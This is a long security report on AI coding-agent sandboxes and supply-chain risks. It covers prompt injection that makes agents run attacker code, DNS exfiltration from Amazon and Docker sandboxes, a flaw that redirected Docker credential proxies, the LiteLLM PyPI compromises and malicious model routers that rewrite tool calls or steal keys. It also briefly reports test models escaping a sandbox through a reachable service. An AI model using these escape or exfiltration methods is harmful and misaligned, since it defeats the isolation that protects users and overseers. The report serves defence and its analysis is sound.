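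Current agents can follow planted instructions during ordinary work. AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* describes an attack on Claude Code and Codex CLI, running models such as Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, in which the user only had to ask for an assessment of a third-party library's code. The planted instructions led to the attacker's code running on the user's machine.

In February 2026, Google patched another Antigravity flaw reported by Pillar, even though attackers needed indirect prompt injection to trigger it, according to SecurityWeek. That attack used an ordinary file search and bypassed Secure Mode. Google may have decided differently on the two later reports because one attack required a restart and the other required Secure Mode to be off.

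Pillar has the better argument about whether to fix these flaws. A sandbox is meant to limit the damage after somebody has misled the model, so it makes little sense to discount a sandbox flaw because exploiting it requires misleading the model. Google's reasons are more useful for deciding which flaws to fix first.

### NVIDIA's controls and the routes they close

*Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, from NVIDIA's AI red team, recommends that the operating system enforce sandbox restrictions. This is because an agent program can inspect a command before running it, but cannot control the programs that the command launches.

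NVIDIA considers three controls mandatory: restricting network access, blocking writes outside the project folder, and blocking writes to configuration files wherever they are. The first two would not have prevented the four file attacks, because the agent wrote inside the project and the program that ran the file was outside the sandbox. The third is unusually strict because the editor must not even ask the user to approve a change to these files. Only the user may edit them, by hand.

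NVIDIA also recommends putting the whole editor in the sandbox, along with the hooks and other helpers it starts, and giving the sandbox a separate kernel, usually with a virtual machine. It further recommends asking the user to approve every action that would break the isolation rules, even if they have approved the same action before. The controls apply to Pillar's findings as follows.

| Control | What it closes | What it leaves open |
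|---|---|---|
| Block writes to configuration files | Hook settings and task definitions; Git configuration, if the rule also covers renamed Git folders | A replaced Python interpreter, which is a program |
| Sandbox the editor and its helpers | Unrestricted execution by the hook engine, Git extension, Python extension and task runner | Commands that the developer runs in a separate terminal, such as "git diff" |
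| Use a separate kernel | Antigravity's route through macOS; access to the host's Docker service, unless someone connects it | Files shared with an editor on the host |
| Ask for approval of each exception | Standing exemptions such as Codex's Git list; standing permission to use Docker | Files that the rules already let the agent write; approvals given without reading |

Sandboxing the editor along with the agent protects against the most attack routes. The hostile file still runs, but under the agent's restrictions instead of with the user's full permissions. A virtual machine gives this protection only if the editor runs inside it too. If a developer opens the agent's folder in an editor outside the virtual machine, that editor's extensions may run whatever the agent left there.

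Vendors can also make narrower changes. For hooks, Cohen suggests either showing an approval prompt that names both the command and the file it came from, or running hooks under the same restrictions as the agent's other commands. Lisichkin wants editors to stop automatically running configuration that an agent has written. The editor would have to track who wrote each file, which Pillar's own security product is also designed to do.

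### Costs for developers

Agents often have good reasons to edit configuration files. Under NVIDIA's rule, a developer who wants an agent to add a build task or a hook would have to make the change by hand. Protecting the Python interpreter in the same way would be more disruptive, because starting a Python project normally includes setting up a virtual environment. Lisichkin's other suggestion, turning off the automatic search for interpreters, is less disruptive, though the developer would probably have to select one manually.

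Sandboxing the whole editor takes more work. Extensions may need the network, a debugger, a local database or the user's Git credentials, and somebody has to permit each one. Lisichkin says that writing a deny-by-default profile can mean spending a week tracking down unexplained hangs because the profile doesn't allow some system service. Moving the work into a virtual machine takes similar effort, since tools and credentials have to be available there too.

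NVIDIA acknowledges that repeated prompts cause approval fatigue, but it rejects the usual remedy of approving an action once for all later uses. It proposes making prompts rare instead. The agent can read and write freely in the project, except for configuration files, and can perform a short list of specific operations that a task needs. Company policy forbids access to the most sensitive files, even if the user approves it. Only the remaining actions trigger a prompt.

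Backslash recommends two easy protections. Users can keep automatic tasks off, and they can keep on Workspace Trust, which restricts what a project can run until the user marks it as trusted. Users have to check these settings themselves because updating the editor does not change them.

NVIDIA recommends requiring approval before sandboxed programs make network connections, except to a short list of permitted destinations. It also recommends sending DNS queries, which look up the addresses of websites, only to designated servers, because an attacker can hide stolen data in the queries.

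## Hosted sandboxes: leaks through DNS and credential proxies

Researchers have found real products with the DNS gap that NVIDIA warned about. BeyondTrust (2026), a security company, showed in March that code in one of Amazon's hosted sandboxes could send data out through DNS queries, although Amazon had advertised the sandbox as completely isolated. In November, Docker fixed a flaw that could make its sandbox product send a user's API keys (secret strings that identify a customer to an online service) to an attacker's server. In both cases the code stayed inside its virtual machine, and the attacker did not need to leave a file for an outside program to run.

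### How a lookup carries data

Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Code Interpreter runs code for agents in a small virtual machine. For example, if a user uploads a spreadsheet and asks for averages, the agent can write a short Python program and run it there. Customers choose one of three network modes. Public mode gives the code full internet access. Sandbox mode is meant to let it reach only S3, Amazon's file storage service. VPC mode puts it in a virtual private cloud, a private network that the customer configures.

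To connect to a server by name, a program first looks up the server's numerical address in the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory of names. The query goes to a resolver, a server that answers lookups for many programs. If the resolver has no stored answer, it asks the name server that the domain's owner has designated. A domain's owner can therefore run this name server and record the names that other people's programs look up under that domain.

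DNS queries are enough to move data. Malicious code can encode part of a file as letters and digits, put them in front of the attacker's domain and look up the resulting name. No computer with that name has to exist, because the attacker only needs the query to reach their name server. In BeyondTrust's demonstration, each query carried up to 60 characters of encoded output, or 45 bytes, so a password fits into one query, while a one-megabyte file would take more than 22,000. The attacker can also send commands back by encoding them in the IP addresses the name server returns.

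Sandbox mode allowed DNS lookups because customers had asked for access to S3, and code needs lookups to find it. But it allowed lookups of any name, not only Amazon's. When BeyondTrust's researchers tried to connect from the sandbox to an outside server, the connection failed as it should, but the lookup reached a server they were monitoring. Amazon asked for a fuller demonstration, so the researchers built a remote shell that worked entirely through DNS lookups and replies. It let a person outside type commands into the sandbox and read the results.

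An attacker first has to get code into the sandbox. BeyondTrust planted instructions in a spreadsheet, and the agent then wrote the attacker's code into its own analysis program. A compromised package would also work, and Code Interpreter included more than 270 third-party packages. A text guardrail might catch the planted instructions, but the stolen data goes from the sandbox to the DNS resolver without passing through the model.

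### The cloud role sets the damage

The attacker's code could do whatever the sandbox's IAM role allowed. An IAM role is a set of permissions that a program in Amazon's cloud uses through temporary credentials. If the sandbox had no role, the attacker would get little more than the files in the session, such as the uploaded spreadsheet. BeyondTrust used a role to list the S3 storage in a test account, then sent out files containing made-up customer records, API keys and revenue figures.

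Developers could easily attach a role that was too powerful. The default role in Amazon's starter toolkit for AgentCore could read all S3 storage in the customer's account and had full access to its DynamoDB databases. It could also read every secret in Secrets Manager, where customers keep passwords and keys. AgentCore's components can also share a role. If the gateway needs to read secrets, a program that shares its role can read them too, even if it only calculates averages.

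In September 2026, BeyondTrust published two flaws in the Python library that developers use to control AgentCore. Infosecurity Magazine's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Flaws Could Expose AWS Credentials* reports that a crafted package name could run a command inside the sandbox, and that BeyondTrust then found a way around Amazon's first fix. The researchers did not escape the virtual machine either time, but they could read the role's temporary credentials, so the damage again depended on the role's permissions. Version 1.18.1 of the library fixes both flaws.

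### Amazon's defence of sandbox mode

BeyondTrust reported the DNS problem on 1 September 2025, and Amazon reproduced it within three days. Amazon deployed a fix on 1 November but soon withdrew it, citing "other factors". In December it decided to change the documentation instead of fixing the problem. The description of sandbox mode went from "no external access" to "limited external network access". Amazon rated the severity at 7.5 out of 10 and sent the researcher a $100 gift card.

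Amazon said publicly that the service was working as expected. It said DNS lookups were enabled so that S3 would work, and that customers who needed complete isolation should use VPC mode, where they control lookups themselves. The Hacker News reported that Amazon also recommended a DNS firewall, which filters lookups by domain name.

This defence explains why sandbox mode needed some DNS lookups, but not why it needed all of them, since a resolver that answered only for the names S3 uses would have met the stated purpose. Customers who had relied on the original description also had no reason to expect a route to the outside. Amazon closed the route on 15 April 2026, a month after the disclosure. BeyondTrust confirms that data can no longer leave this way, so this flaw is no longer a reason to follow its earlier advice to move sensitive work out of sandbox mode.

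VPC mode is still a reasonable choice for sensitive work, but it takes more effort. The customer has to set up connections to the Amazon services the code needs, rules for other traffic, and controls on DNS lookups. If the private network's resolver answers queries for any domain name, code in the sandbox could still leak data through DNS.

### Outbound control beyond web traffic

Docker Sandboxes, Docker's virtual-machine product for coding agents, had a similar DNS flaw. According to OSV's *Docker Sandboxes network egress allowlist bypass via unfiltered DNS resolution* (2026), the product applied its list of permitted destinations to web traffic but not to DNS lookups. Code in the sandbox sent its lookups to Docker's own DNS server, which forwarded every name to the resolver of the developer's computer. MITRE's *CVE-2026-12039* (2026) credits Sophie Lemos with the discovery and lists versions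 from 0.13.0 up to but not including 0.33.0 as affected.

Sending DNS queries only to designated servers, as NVIDIA advises, is not enough to prevent leaks. The servers also have to refuse names that the network policy doesn't allow. Docker's sandbox had a designated server, but data could still get out because the server did not check the names.

According to Docker's *Isolation layers*, ordinary connections from the sandbox, including all web traffic, now pass through a proxy, a program on the developer's computer that checks each destination against the sandbox's policy. The sandbox turns off UDP by default, a simpler way of sending data that many programs use for calls or video, and blocks ICMP, which the "ping" command uses. The proxy and its policy are outside the virtual machine, so code inside cannot switch them off, even though the agent has administrator rights there.

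Filtering by destination also has limits. According to Docker's release notes (2026), blocking by host name is less reliable when a permitted and a forbidden host share an address. A permitted site may also accept uploads from anyone, and a destination filter cannot distinguish a useful upload from one that contains stolen data. In one of its attacks on OpenShell, another sandbox for agents, Lasso Security used a GitHub pull request, which is a proposed change to a project's code. The sandbox's default settings allowed the traffic, and the data at risk included the user's API keys.

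### How a credential proxy works

Agents usually need an API key for their model provider. The simplest way to supply it is to put it in the sandbox, but malicious code there may be able to read it. In April 2026 a researcher found this problem in Daytona, a hosted sandbox. According to Daytona's *Security Advisory* (2026), signing in from the command line placed the user's key in the memory of a process inside the sandbox. The default setup allowed anyone with a shell there to become administrator without a password, read the key and impersonate the user. Daytona patched the problem the same day.

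A credential proxy avoids this by keeping the key outside the sandbox. In Docker's version, described in *Manage credentials*, the real key stays on the developer's computer, normally in the operating system's password store. The agent gets a placeholder, so code that searches the whole sandbox won't find the real key. When the agent sends a request to its model provider, the proxy checks whether the destination matches a service that needs a key. If so, it writes the real key into the request and forwards it over an encrypted connection.

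Malicious code can still use the API key without being able to copy it, as with the forwarded login key in Docker's account of the pager attack, and the user pays for the code's requests to the model provider. A service might also repeat the key in a reply, for example in an error message that quotes the request. Docker's proxy searches replies for keys that users set up themselves for other services, and masks those that appear in several common encodings. Docker warns that this cannot catch every case, such as a key split across separate fields.

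### The changed kit in Docker Sandboxes

In Docker Sandboxes, a kit specifies which key the proxy should send to which destination. A kit is a package that sets up an agent and declares the services it uses. Third parties can publish kits. When a user first runs one, Docker asks them to approve the keys it requests and the domains that may receive them, then stores the answer.

Peyton Kennedy of Endor Labs found CVE-2026-136998, a flaw in how Docker used that stored answer. On later runs, the software checked only whether the user had approved the service, such as Anthropic, and not whether the destination was the approved one, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *请升级：Docker 沙箱曝泄密漏洞，影响 OpenAI、GitHub 等 AI 服务*.

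Suppose a developer approves a kit that sends an Anthropic key to Anthropic. The kit's publisher, or someone who has taken over the publisher's account, later releases an update that changes the destination to another server. When the agent sends a request to that server, the proxy adds the real key without asking the developer. The policy log records an allowed connection but not that it carried a key, so an administrator reading the log would have little reason to investigate.

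The kit's settings can redirect the key without prompt injection. The proxy adds the key after the request leaves the sandbox, so a text guardrail on the model's input and output would never receive the key, and one that checked the agent's request would receive only the placeholder.

PCQuest lists versions from 0.43.0 up to, but not including, 0.55.0 as affected. Docker released 0.55.0 with the fix on 30 November 2026. It had released an earlier version, 0.39.0, on 19 August, so the flawed versions were in use for less than four months. The flaw affected 13 built-in services that shared the same code: Anthropic, Copilot, Cursor, Devin, Droid, GitHub, Google, Groq, Mistral, Nebius, OpenAI, OpenRouter and xAI. Endor Labs demonstrated the attack with a test Anthropic key but did not confirm widespread exploitation.

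The attack also worked only if the user had approved a third-party kit and stored a key, and the kit then became malicious. Docker's own kits do not ask for this approval, so their users rely on Docker to keep its publishing account secure.

Version 0.55.0 requires a kit to use only the approved destinations. It keeps separate lists for API keys and for OAuth, a sign-in method that issues tokens. If a kit requests a new domain, the user gets a new prompt. When nobody is present to answer the first request for a key, as in automated builds, the sandbox starts without that key.

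NVIDIA recommends injecting secrets from outside the sandbox, as Docker does. NVIDIA also has a rule that approving an action once should not cover later uses. This would be impractical for requests to a model provider, since an agent may send hundreds in one task and each would need approval. Tying the approval to the exact destination, and asking again only when the destination changes, gives most of the protection with far fewer prompts.

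### What a stolen key is worth

Help Net Security's *Bots exploited leaked AWS key from Docker image in under 8 seconds* (2026) describes an experiment on leaked keys in which Billy Tsouvalas and Nick Nikiforakis of Stony Brook University published 300 decoy software packages containing keys for Amazon's cloud, OpenAI and Anthropic. In the first round of 100 packages, the median time before somebody used an Amazon key was 51 seconds.

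People who found the AI keys tested them early but often waited before spending the account balance. About a month after the last package in that round, one OpenAI key received 143 requests in under 24 hours, which used more than 18 million input tokens and emptied the account. The researchers suspect that thieves resell working keys during the wait. A user whose key leaked through a hostile kit might notice nothing unusual for weeks.

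In the second round, some of the AI keys had restricted permissions, and nobody used those to consume tokens. A thief with a particular target might still want whatever a restricted key allows. But limiting a key's permissions, like limiting an IAM role, reduces the loss however the key leaks. The same holds for the provider keys that model routers store.

### Scoring the layers of a sandbox

Lisichkin concluded from the Docker Desktop attack that a sandbox should be judged by the background services it can reach as well as by the system calls it blocks. AgentCore's resolver and Docker's credential proxy both support this view, because each was outside the sandbox, accepted requests from the code inside, and had access that the code lacked. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that models under test had left a sandbox through a service they were allowed to reach. TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red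 herring* uses the incident to argue for a common way of scoring sandboxes.

The head of the software company Coder, who wrote the article, recommends the scheme in *The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy*, which georgebuilds published in March 2026. It divides a sandbox into seven layers: compute isolation, resource limits, files, network, credentials, control over actions, and logging. Each layer is scored from 0 to 4 for strength and from 0 to 3 for granularity.

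A strength of 0 means no enforcement, and 1 means a restriction that the sandboxed program can ignore. At 2, software outside the program's control enforces the rule, but an operator could reconfigure it. At 3, the operating system kernel enforces the rule irreversibly. At 4, whatever needs protection is not in the sandbox at all. Granularity runs from an on-off switch at 1, through lists of what is allowed or blocked, to separate policies for each resource at 3.

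Applied to the two flaws, these definitions give roughly the following strengths.

| Layer | AgentCore's sandbox mode before the April fix | Docker Sandboxes with CVE-2026-136998 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute isolation | 4: a separate virtual machine | 4: a separate virtual machine |
| Network | 0 for lookups, whatever the score for other traffic | 2: a proxy outside the sandbox enforces the policy |
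| Credentials | 0 or 1: code inside can use the role's permissions | 3 or 4: the key stays outside the sandbox |

AgentCore fits the pattern that georgebuilds calls a false sense of security: a strong virtual machine with an open network and usable credentials. The taxonomy counts data theft as addressed only if files, network and credentials all score at least 2. AgentCore fails that test if DNS lookups are scored separately from web traffic.

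The Docker flaw is harder to classify because its strength scores would probably pass the test. Code in the sandbox could not read the key, but the proxy allowed or blocked each service as a whole, even though users had approved particular destinations. The test uses only strength, so it would not detect this weakness in granularity.

georgebuilds also suggests combining products and taking the higher score at each layer. This works only if the stronger product handles all the relevant traffic. A strict web filter adds nothing against a leak through DNS. *AI Code Sandboxes* (2026), a comparative study, ranks products separately on each criterion and gives no overall ranking, which avoids hiding one weak layer behind several strong ones.

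Most of the taxonomy's scores for 26 products are based on documentation, according to the TechRadar article. Before these flaws became public, scores based on documentation would have been too high for both Amazon and Docker. The project also supplies a program that tests a running sandbox. A DNS test needs an outside server that records incoming lookups, because the attempt to connect appeared to have failed when observed from inside AgentCore's sandbox.

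## LiteLLM: the malicious releases of March 2026

A model router holds the same kind of secrets as Docker's credential proxy, but often for a whole organisation instead of one developer. BerriAI's LiteLLM is an open-source router that gives programs one interface to many model providers. On 24 March 2026, a criminal group called TeamPCP published two versions of LiteLLM whose code stole credentials from the machines it ran on.

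Developers use LiteLLM either as a library inside a Python program or as a proxy server that many applications and agents share. They usually install it from the Python Package Index (PyPI), the public collection from which Python's installer, pip, downloads packages. ITPro's *LiteLLM PyPI compromise* reports more than 95 million downloads a month at the time of the attack. The attack doesn't seem to have driven users away, since pepy.tech's *litellm* (2026) shows about 97 million downloads over 30 days in late 2026.

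### The route through Trivy

Trivy is Aqua Security's open-source scanner for known software vulnerabilities. Many projects run it in their build pipeline, the automated steps that test, package and publish each new version. Aqua disclosed a break-in on 1 March and replaced its credentials over several days instead of all at once. According to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks* (2026), Aqua thinks the attacker may have used a still-valid token to copy the new credentials. On 19 March, TeamPCP published a version of Trivy that stole secrets from the pipelines that ran it.

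LiteLLM's pipeline installed the Trivy scanner without specifying a version. In *Security Townhall Updates*, the company's chief executive and chief technology officer, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), name two further causes: all the pipeline's steps shared one environment, and that environment's variables contained permanent credentials for publishing LiteLLM. Trivy only needed to read code, but it could therefore also read the token for uploading new versions to PyPI. In *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM*, Proulx (2026) counted more than 230 secrets that the job running Trivy could access.

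Proulx also sampled that job's logs from 19 to 24 March, and in every one the job had installed the clean version of Trivy. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* (2026) attributes the leak to Trivy's add-on for GitHub's build service, but Proulx found no use of that add-on in LiteLLM's code. The malicious program may have arrived as a direct download or a Docker image, perhaps on a developer's computer. PyPI and LiteLLM accept that the token leaked through Trivy, and this is the most likely explanation, but nobody has published proof of the exact route.

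### Two versions, thirteen minutes apart

The attackers uploaded versions 1.82.7 (at 10:39 UTC) and 1.82.8 (at 10:52 UTC) directly to PyPI, so a developer who inspected LiteLLM's source code on GitHub would have found nothing wrong.

In 1.82.7, the malicious code was in the proxy server file. It ran when a program imported the proxy module, which a program that uses LiteLLM only as a library may never do. According to HiddenLayer's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026), version 1.82.8 contained the same code and added a startup file. Python reads such files whenever it starts, mainly to find packages, but also runs certain lines of code in them. Once 1.82.8 was installed, any Python program in the same environment would start the malware, even one unrelated to LiteLLM. Snyk points out that pip is itself a Python program, so the malware could run while a pipeline was still installing other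 packages.

The LiteLLM file worked much like the shell startup file in the Cursor attack, but the installer put it in place as part of an ordinary update, without any planted instruction.

### Discovery and removal

Callum McMahon, a research scientist at FutureSearch, found the malware because it crashed a computer. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) explains that a plugin running in Cursor depended on LiteLLM, so installing the plugin also installed the new version. The startup file launched a second Python process to steal data, but that process also read the startup file and launched another, and the processes multiplied until the machine ran out of memory. FutureSearch used Claude Code to help find the cause.

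A bug in the malware caused the processes to multiply. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy believes the malware would have gone unnoticed for much longer without the bug (InfoQ, 2026).

A public warning appeared on LiteLLM's GitHub page at 11:48. About an hour later the attackers closed it from Dholakia's hijacked GitHub account. They also filled the discussion with comments such as "Thanks, that helped!" from other hijacked accounts. Then they made 70 of BerriAI's private code repositories public in just over three minutes. Several contained the settings of customers' own LiteLLM servers, so those customers may have lost secrets without installing either malicious version.

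PyPI quarantined LiteLLM, which stopped further downloads, and the two versions were gone for good by 15:27.

### What the malware collected

The malware searched for files and variables that commonly hold secrets:

- private SSH keys, which developers use to log in to other computers
- credentials for Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds
- environment files, in which programs keep passwords and API keys
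- database passwords, Git credentials, the history of typed commands and cryptocurrency wallets
- secrets from Kubernetes, software that runs applications across a group of machines

Besides collecting data from the disk, the malware requested temporary credentials from the cloud provider's internal services and tried to read Amazon's Secrets Manager. If it found a Kubernetes access token, it read every secret that token could reach and tried to install a backdoor on every machine in the cluster. It then encrypted the collected data and sent it to a domain that resembled LiteLLM's own, which the attackers had registered the day before.

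A router's host holds many secrets because the router needs a key for each model provider, a database for its users and settings, and often a cloud role for models that run in the company's own cloud account. A shared router may hold the keys for every team, whereas a normal application might hold only one provider key. Trend Micro nevertheless judges that TeamPCP was not targeting AI systems in particular and reached LiteLLM through developer tools it had already compromised. Many of the affected machines were build servers and developers' computers rather than routers, and these also hold plenty of secrets.

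### Exposure time, downloads and victims

PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives the time from upload to quarantine as 2 hours and 32 minutes. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) gives the exposure as about 40 minutes, and many later reports repeat this, but it cannot be right, because the first user report reached PyPI only after 1 hour and 19 minutes. Snyk's figure of about three hours is much closer, since it puts the quarantine at roughly 13:38, less than half an hour later than PyPI's figure implies. LiteLLM's advice covers anyone who installed the package between 10:39 and 16:00, which is a safer guide than its 40-minute figure.

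Daniel Hnyk of FutureSearch counted only 46,996 downloads because his count covers just 46 minutes (Willison, 2026). PyPI counted more than 119,000 over the full period. HiddenLayer gives 16,846 for version 1.82.7, which was the newest version for just 13 minutes, and 102,293 for version 1.82.8. The total of 119,139 matches PyPI's count, so PyPI's figure is the one to use.

PyPI also used the count to estimate how many users install whatever version is newest. LiteLLM normally gets about 1,700 installs a minute, or about 258,000 in 152 minutes. The malicious versions received 46% of that number, so nearly half of all installs probably had no fixed version.

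None of this gives the number of victims. Build servers often start from an empty machine and download every package again, so one company can account for hundreds of downloads in a day. Some downloads go to mirrors, which copy packages without running them. A person who installed 1.82.7 and never imported the proxy module probably lost nothing. But a company may also download a package once and copy it to many of its machines, and PyPI would count that as one download.

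The stolen data is better evidence. In August the security company Hudson Rock obtained a 153-gigabyte archive from the attack. According to Help Net Security's *153GB of stolen credentials surface after LiteLLM supply chain attack* (2026), the archive has 433,909 files, and Hudson Rock traced 118,829 collections of build-server data to 2,488 corporate domains, or about 48 per domain. The archive has more than three files for every download, and the malicious code in version 1.82.8 ran each time Python started, so many files probably came from the same machines.

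CloudSEK (2026), a security company that found a similar number of organisations, describes its 434,000 files as 434,000 build pipelines, which is probably far too many. It is more careful about the organisations, warning that a name in the data does not prove a break-in. The true number of affected organisations could also be higher than 2,488, because many files contain working passwords but nothing that identifies their owner.

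### Attribution

Snyk lists PCPcat, Persy_PCP, ShellForce and DeadCatx3 as other names for TeamPCP, so reports that use different names may be describing the same group. The best technical evidence linking the attacks is a public encryption key that the security company Wiz found in the malware used against Trivy, another scanner called KICS, and LiteLLM. Only someone with the matching private key can decrypt the stolen data, so a copycat would have had little reason to reuse the public key. The attackers also wrote "teampcp owns BerriAI" across BerriAI's GitHub pages, but anyone could have used TeamPCP's name.

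Australian police arrested two alleged members of TeamPCP on 26 August 2026. Help Net Security's *Two alleged TeamPCP hackers arrested over global supply chain attacks* (2026) names LiteLLM among the group's alleged targets, but no court has tested the charges yet. Krebs (2026), in *Two Alleged ‘TeamPCP’ Hackers Arrested in Australia*, treats Shai-Hulud, a worm that spreads through software packages, as TeamPCP's tool, while Charlie Eriksen of the security company Aikido says that the group copied it and that nobody knows who made the original. Their disagreement doesn't affect the question of who attacked LiteLLM.

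### Stolen credentials and untouched model traffic

Snyk and HiddenLayer analysed the malicious code and describe credential theft and a backdoor, but no changes to prompts or responses. The attackers could have copied conversations or rewritten tool calls, as some malicious routers do, because their code ran inside the proxy server, where every message is in plaintext. The backdoor checked an attacker's server every five minutes for another program to run. At the time of Snyk's analysis, the server returned only YouTube links, but the attackers could have replaced these with something harmful at any time.

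A text guardrail would not have detected or stopped the theft, because LiteLLM could keep relaying requests and responses unchanged while the malware ran. The malware started when Python started or when a program loaded the proxy module, whether or not anyone had sent a prompt. It read secrets from the host and uploaded them over its own encrypted connection.

Restricting outgoing connections had a better chance of working. A router's host needs to reach little besides its model providers and a database, so a short list of permitted destinations would have blocked the upload to a day-old domain. Such a list is harder to maintain on a developer's computer, which connects to new websites all the time.

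### Pinning and waiting

Users of LiteLLM's official Docker image were not affected, because the image pinned each package to an exact version and so did not pick up the malicious releases. People who built their own image during those hours without pinning LiteLLM's version could get the malware. LiteLLM says its hosted service was also unaffected, as was anyone who stayed on version 1.82.6 or earlier.

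Pinning LiteLLM alone isn't enough if another package installs it as a dependency, which is how it got onto McMahon's computer. FutureSearch found 2,337 packages that depended on LiteLLM, and 88% of them allowed the malicious versions. PyPI therefore recommends a lock file, which records the exact version of every package, direct or indirect, and a checksum for each package file. A checksum is a short value calculated from a file's contents, so it no longer matches if the file changes.

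A checksum only shows that a file is the one the user asked for. The attackers published with a genuine token, so their files had correct checksums. A developer who created a lock file that morning would have pinned the malware.

PyPI also suggests a cooldown, a setting that makes the installer ignore packages newer than, for example, three days. Since PyPI removed the malicious versions within three hours, even a one-day wait would have been enough. But a cooldown also delays urgent security fixes, which a router needs as much as any other server, unless the user makes an exception for them. It also depends on somebody else finding the malware in time. In March, a user who had installed the new version at once found it, and only because of a bug. PyPI reasonably relies on researchers who scan new packages, but a quieter attack might go unnoticed for more than three days.

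### The new release pipeline and the October compromise

LiteLLM stopped publishing for six days and released version 1.83.0 on 30 March from a rebuilt pipeline. Tests, security scans and publishing would each run in a separate environment, so a malicious scanner could no longer read the publishing credentials. The company began pinning the tools in its pipeline and signing its Docker images so users could check where the images came from. It also planned its own cooldown for upgrades.

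LiteLLM also adopted PyPI's Trusted Publishers, a system in which PyPI gives a project's build service a short-lived token for each release, so the project stores no permanent one. A token stolen through Trivy days earlier would have expired by 24 March. This would not necessarily have stopped TeamPCP, which also controlled a maintainer's GitHub account and might have used it to start a release.

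LiteLLM (2026) acknowledged that on 21 October attackers used its own pipeline to build, sign and publish another malicious version, 1.107.0. The company first suspected a recently patched vulnerability, but its later investigation found that an employee had put the master key of an experimental agent platform in a public repository in May (*How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM*, The Vanguard USA, 2026). The team noticed the mistake but never revoked the key. In October an attacker used it to obtain the GitHub token of the organisation's owner, and then the tokens of two engineers.

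IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM* reports that the company had relaxed a safeguard that week that might still have stopped the release. Publishing normally required an account tied to a particular office laptop, but the company had loosened this rule so that two engineers could release fixes every day. The attacker started the release with one stolen token and approved it with another. The pipeline took its source code from a repository whose name differed from the real one by one hyphen. The release had a genuine signature, and only a user who also checked the build record could have noticed the wrong name.

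This version received about 49,000 downloads in under two hours. Like 1.82.8, it ran whenever Python started, but it also tried to read the provider keys in the router's database. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) reports that several labels of the official Docker image, including "latest" and "main-stable", pointed to the malicious build for more than two and a half hours, so the image no longer protected everyone. Users who had pinned an earlier image or package were safe, and a three-day cooldown on PyPI packages would again have protected those installing from PyPI.

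Anyone who ran one of these versions has to replace every credential the machine could reach, because upgrading LiteLLM does not revoke stolen keys. Datadog Security Labs recommends this for every host or build job that installed one of the March versions. The old credentials also have to stop working before the attacker can use them to read the new ones. Aqua replaced its credentials gradually, which probably gave TeamPCP that chance in March, and in October a single key that LiteLLM had marked for revocation was enough.

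## Third-party model routers: rewritten tool calls and stolen credentials

Unlike TeamPCP, which needed a stolen token to get its code into LiteLLM, the operator of a third-party router doesn't need to break in, because customers choose to send their traffic there. They do so for convenience and lower prices, and some want access from a country that a provider does not serve. In *Your Agent Is Mine*, Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026) tested 428 of these routers. Nine changed tool calls into commands that served an attacker. In 17 cases, someone used planted credentials after they had passed through the router.

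### Why encryption does not help

Encryption protects messages only from parties between the two ends of a connection. When a developer enters a router's address in an agent's settings, the router becomes one of those ends, so it can read each message before encrypting it again for the provider.

Stricter certificate checks can confirm that the agent has reached the router the developer chose, but not that the router returned the model's tool call unchanged. Encrypting the whole message from the agent to the provider would stop the router from reading or changing it, but the router needs to read the name of the requested model to forward the request.

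A request may also pass through several routers. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (Crosley, 2026), a close reading of the study by Liu and colleagues, repeats their example of a developer who buys access from a reseller on Taobao, a Chinese shopping site. The reseller buys from an aggregator, the aggregator uses the commercial router OpenRouter, and OpenRouter sends the request to the company that hosts the model. All of them handle the message as plaintext, but the developer has configured only the reseller's address and cannot see the rest. If the aggregator changes a tool call, an honest reseller will pass on the change without noticing.

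Most agents allow users to connect through a third-party router. *Rewriting the Response Path* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined the 60 most-used applications on OpenRouter. A custom model address made sense for 25 of them, and 23 of those accepted one or let users supply their own credentials.

### Two attacks and two ways to hide one of them

In payload injection, the router changes a tool call on its way from the provider to the agent. For example, it might change only the address from which an install command downloads a script. The result is still a valid call to the right tool, so the agent program accepts it.

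In secret exfiltration, the router copies credentials from the traffic and forwards everything unchanged. The developer cannot observe the copying. Besides API keys, the router can collect system prompts, source files and the values of environment variables, which also pass through it in requests and tool results.

Payload injection leaves evidence, but Liu and colleagues describe two variants that are harder to detect. Dependency-targeted injection replaces a package name in an install command with a similar one that the attacker has registered. The attacker's package comes from the usual public registry, so a filter that checks only the download site lets it through. Once installed, the package may stay on the machine for later sessions. In conditional delivery, the router injects the payload only when a trigger matches, such as a particular tool, a keyword, a type of user, a time of day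 or a number of earlier requests.

The March compromise of LiteLLM, which resulted from the stolen token, gave attackers the same position. Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer* (2026) wrongly attributes it to dependency confusion, a trick that makes an installer fetch a public package instead of a private one with the same name.

### How 428 routers behaved

Liu and colleagues bought access to 28 paid routers on Taobao, on the second-hand marketplace Xianyu and from shops that use Shopify. They collected 400 free ones from public online communities. According to Crosley, they tested each router in four stages:

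1. They registered an account and obtained credentials for the router.
2. They ran a coding agent through the router in a sandbox, on randomly chosen tasks that normally lead to shell commands, package installs and file changes.
3. They executed every tool call that came back and monitored the sandbox for unexpected network connections, file changes and processes.
4. A separate analysis agent reviewed the suspicious runs and classed each as harmless rewriting, potentially malicious or confirmed malicious.

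The researchers counted a router as injecting code only if it had changed a tool call into an attacker-controlled command or package. To detect credential theft, they planted AWS keys and watched for activity in the matching accounts.

| Behaviour | Paid routers (28) | Free routers (400) |
|---|---|---|
| Router injected malicious code into tool calls | 1 | 8 |
| Router hid the injection behind a trigger | 0 | 2 |
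| Somebody used a planted Amazon credential | 0 | 17 |
| Somebody emptied a planted Ethereum wallet | 0 | 1 |

One of the two routers with triggers began tampering only after 50 requests, so a developer who tried it with ten would have found nothing wrong. The other tampered only when a session appeared to be in auto-approve mode and the project used Rust or Go. Other routers may have had triggers that the tests never set off, so the nine caught tampering are a minimum for this collection.

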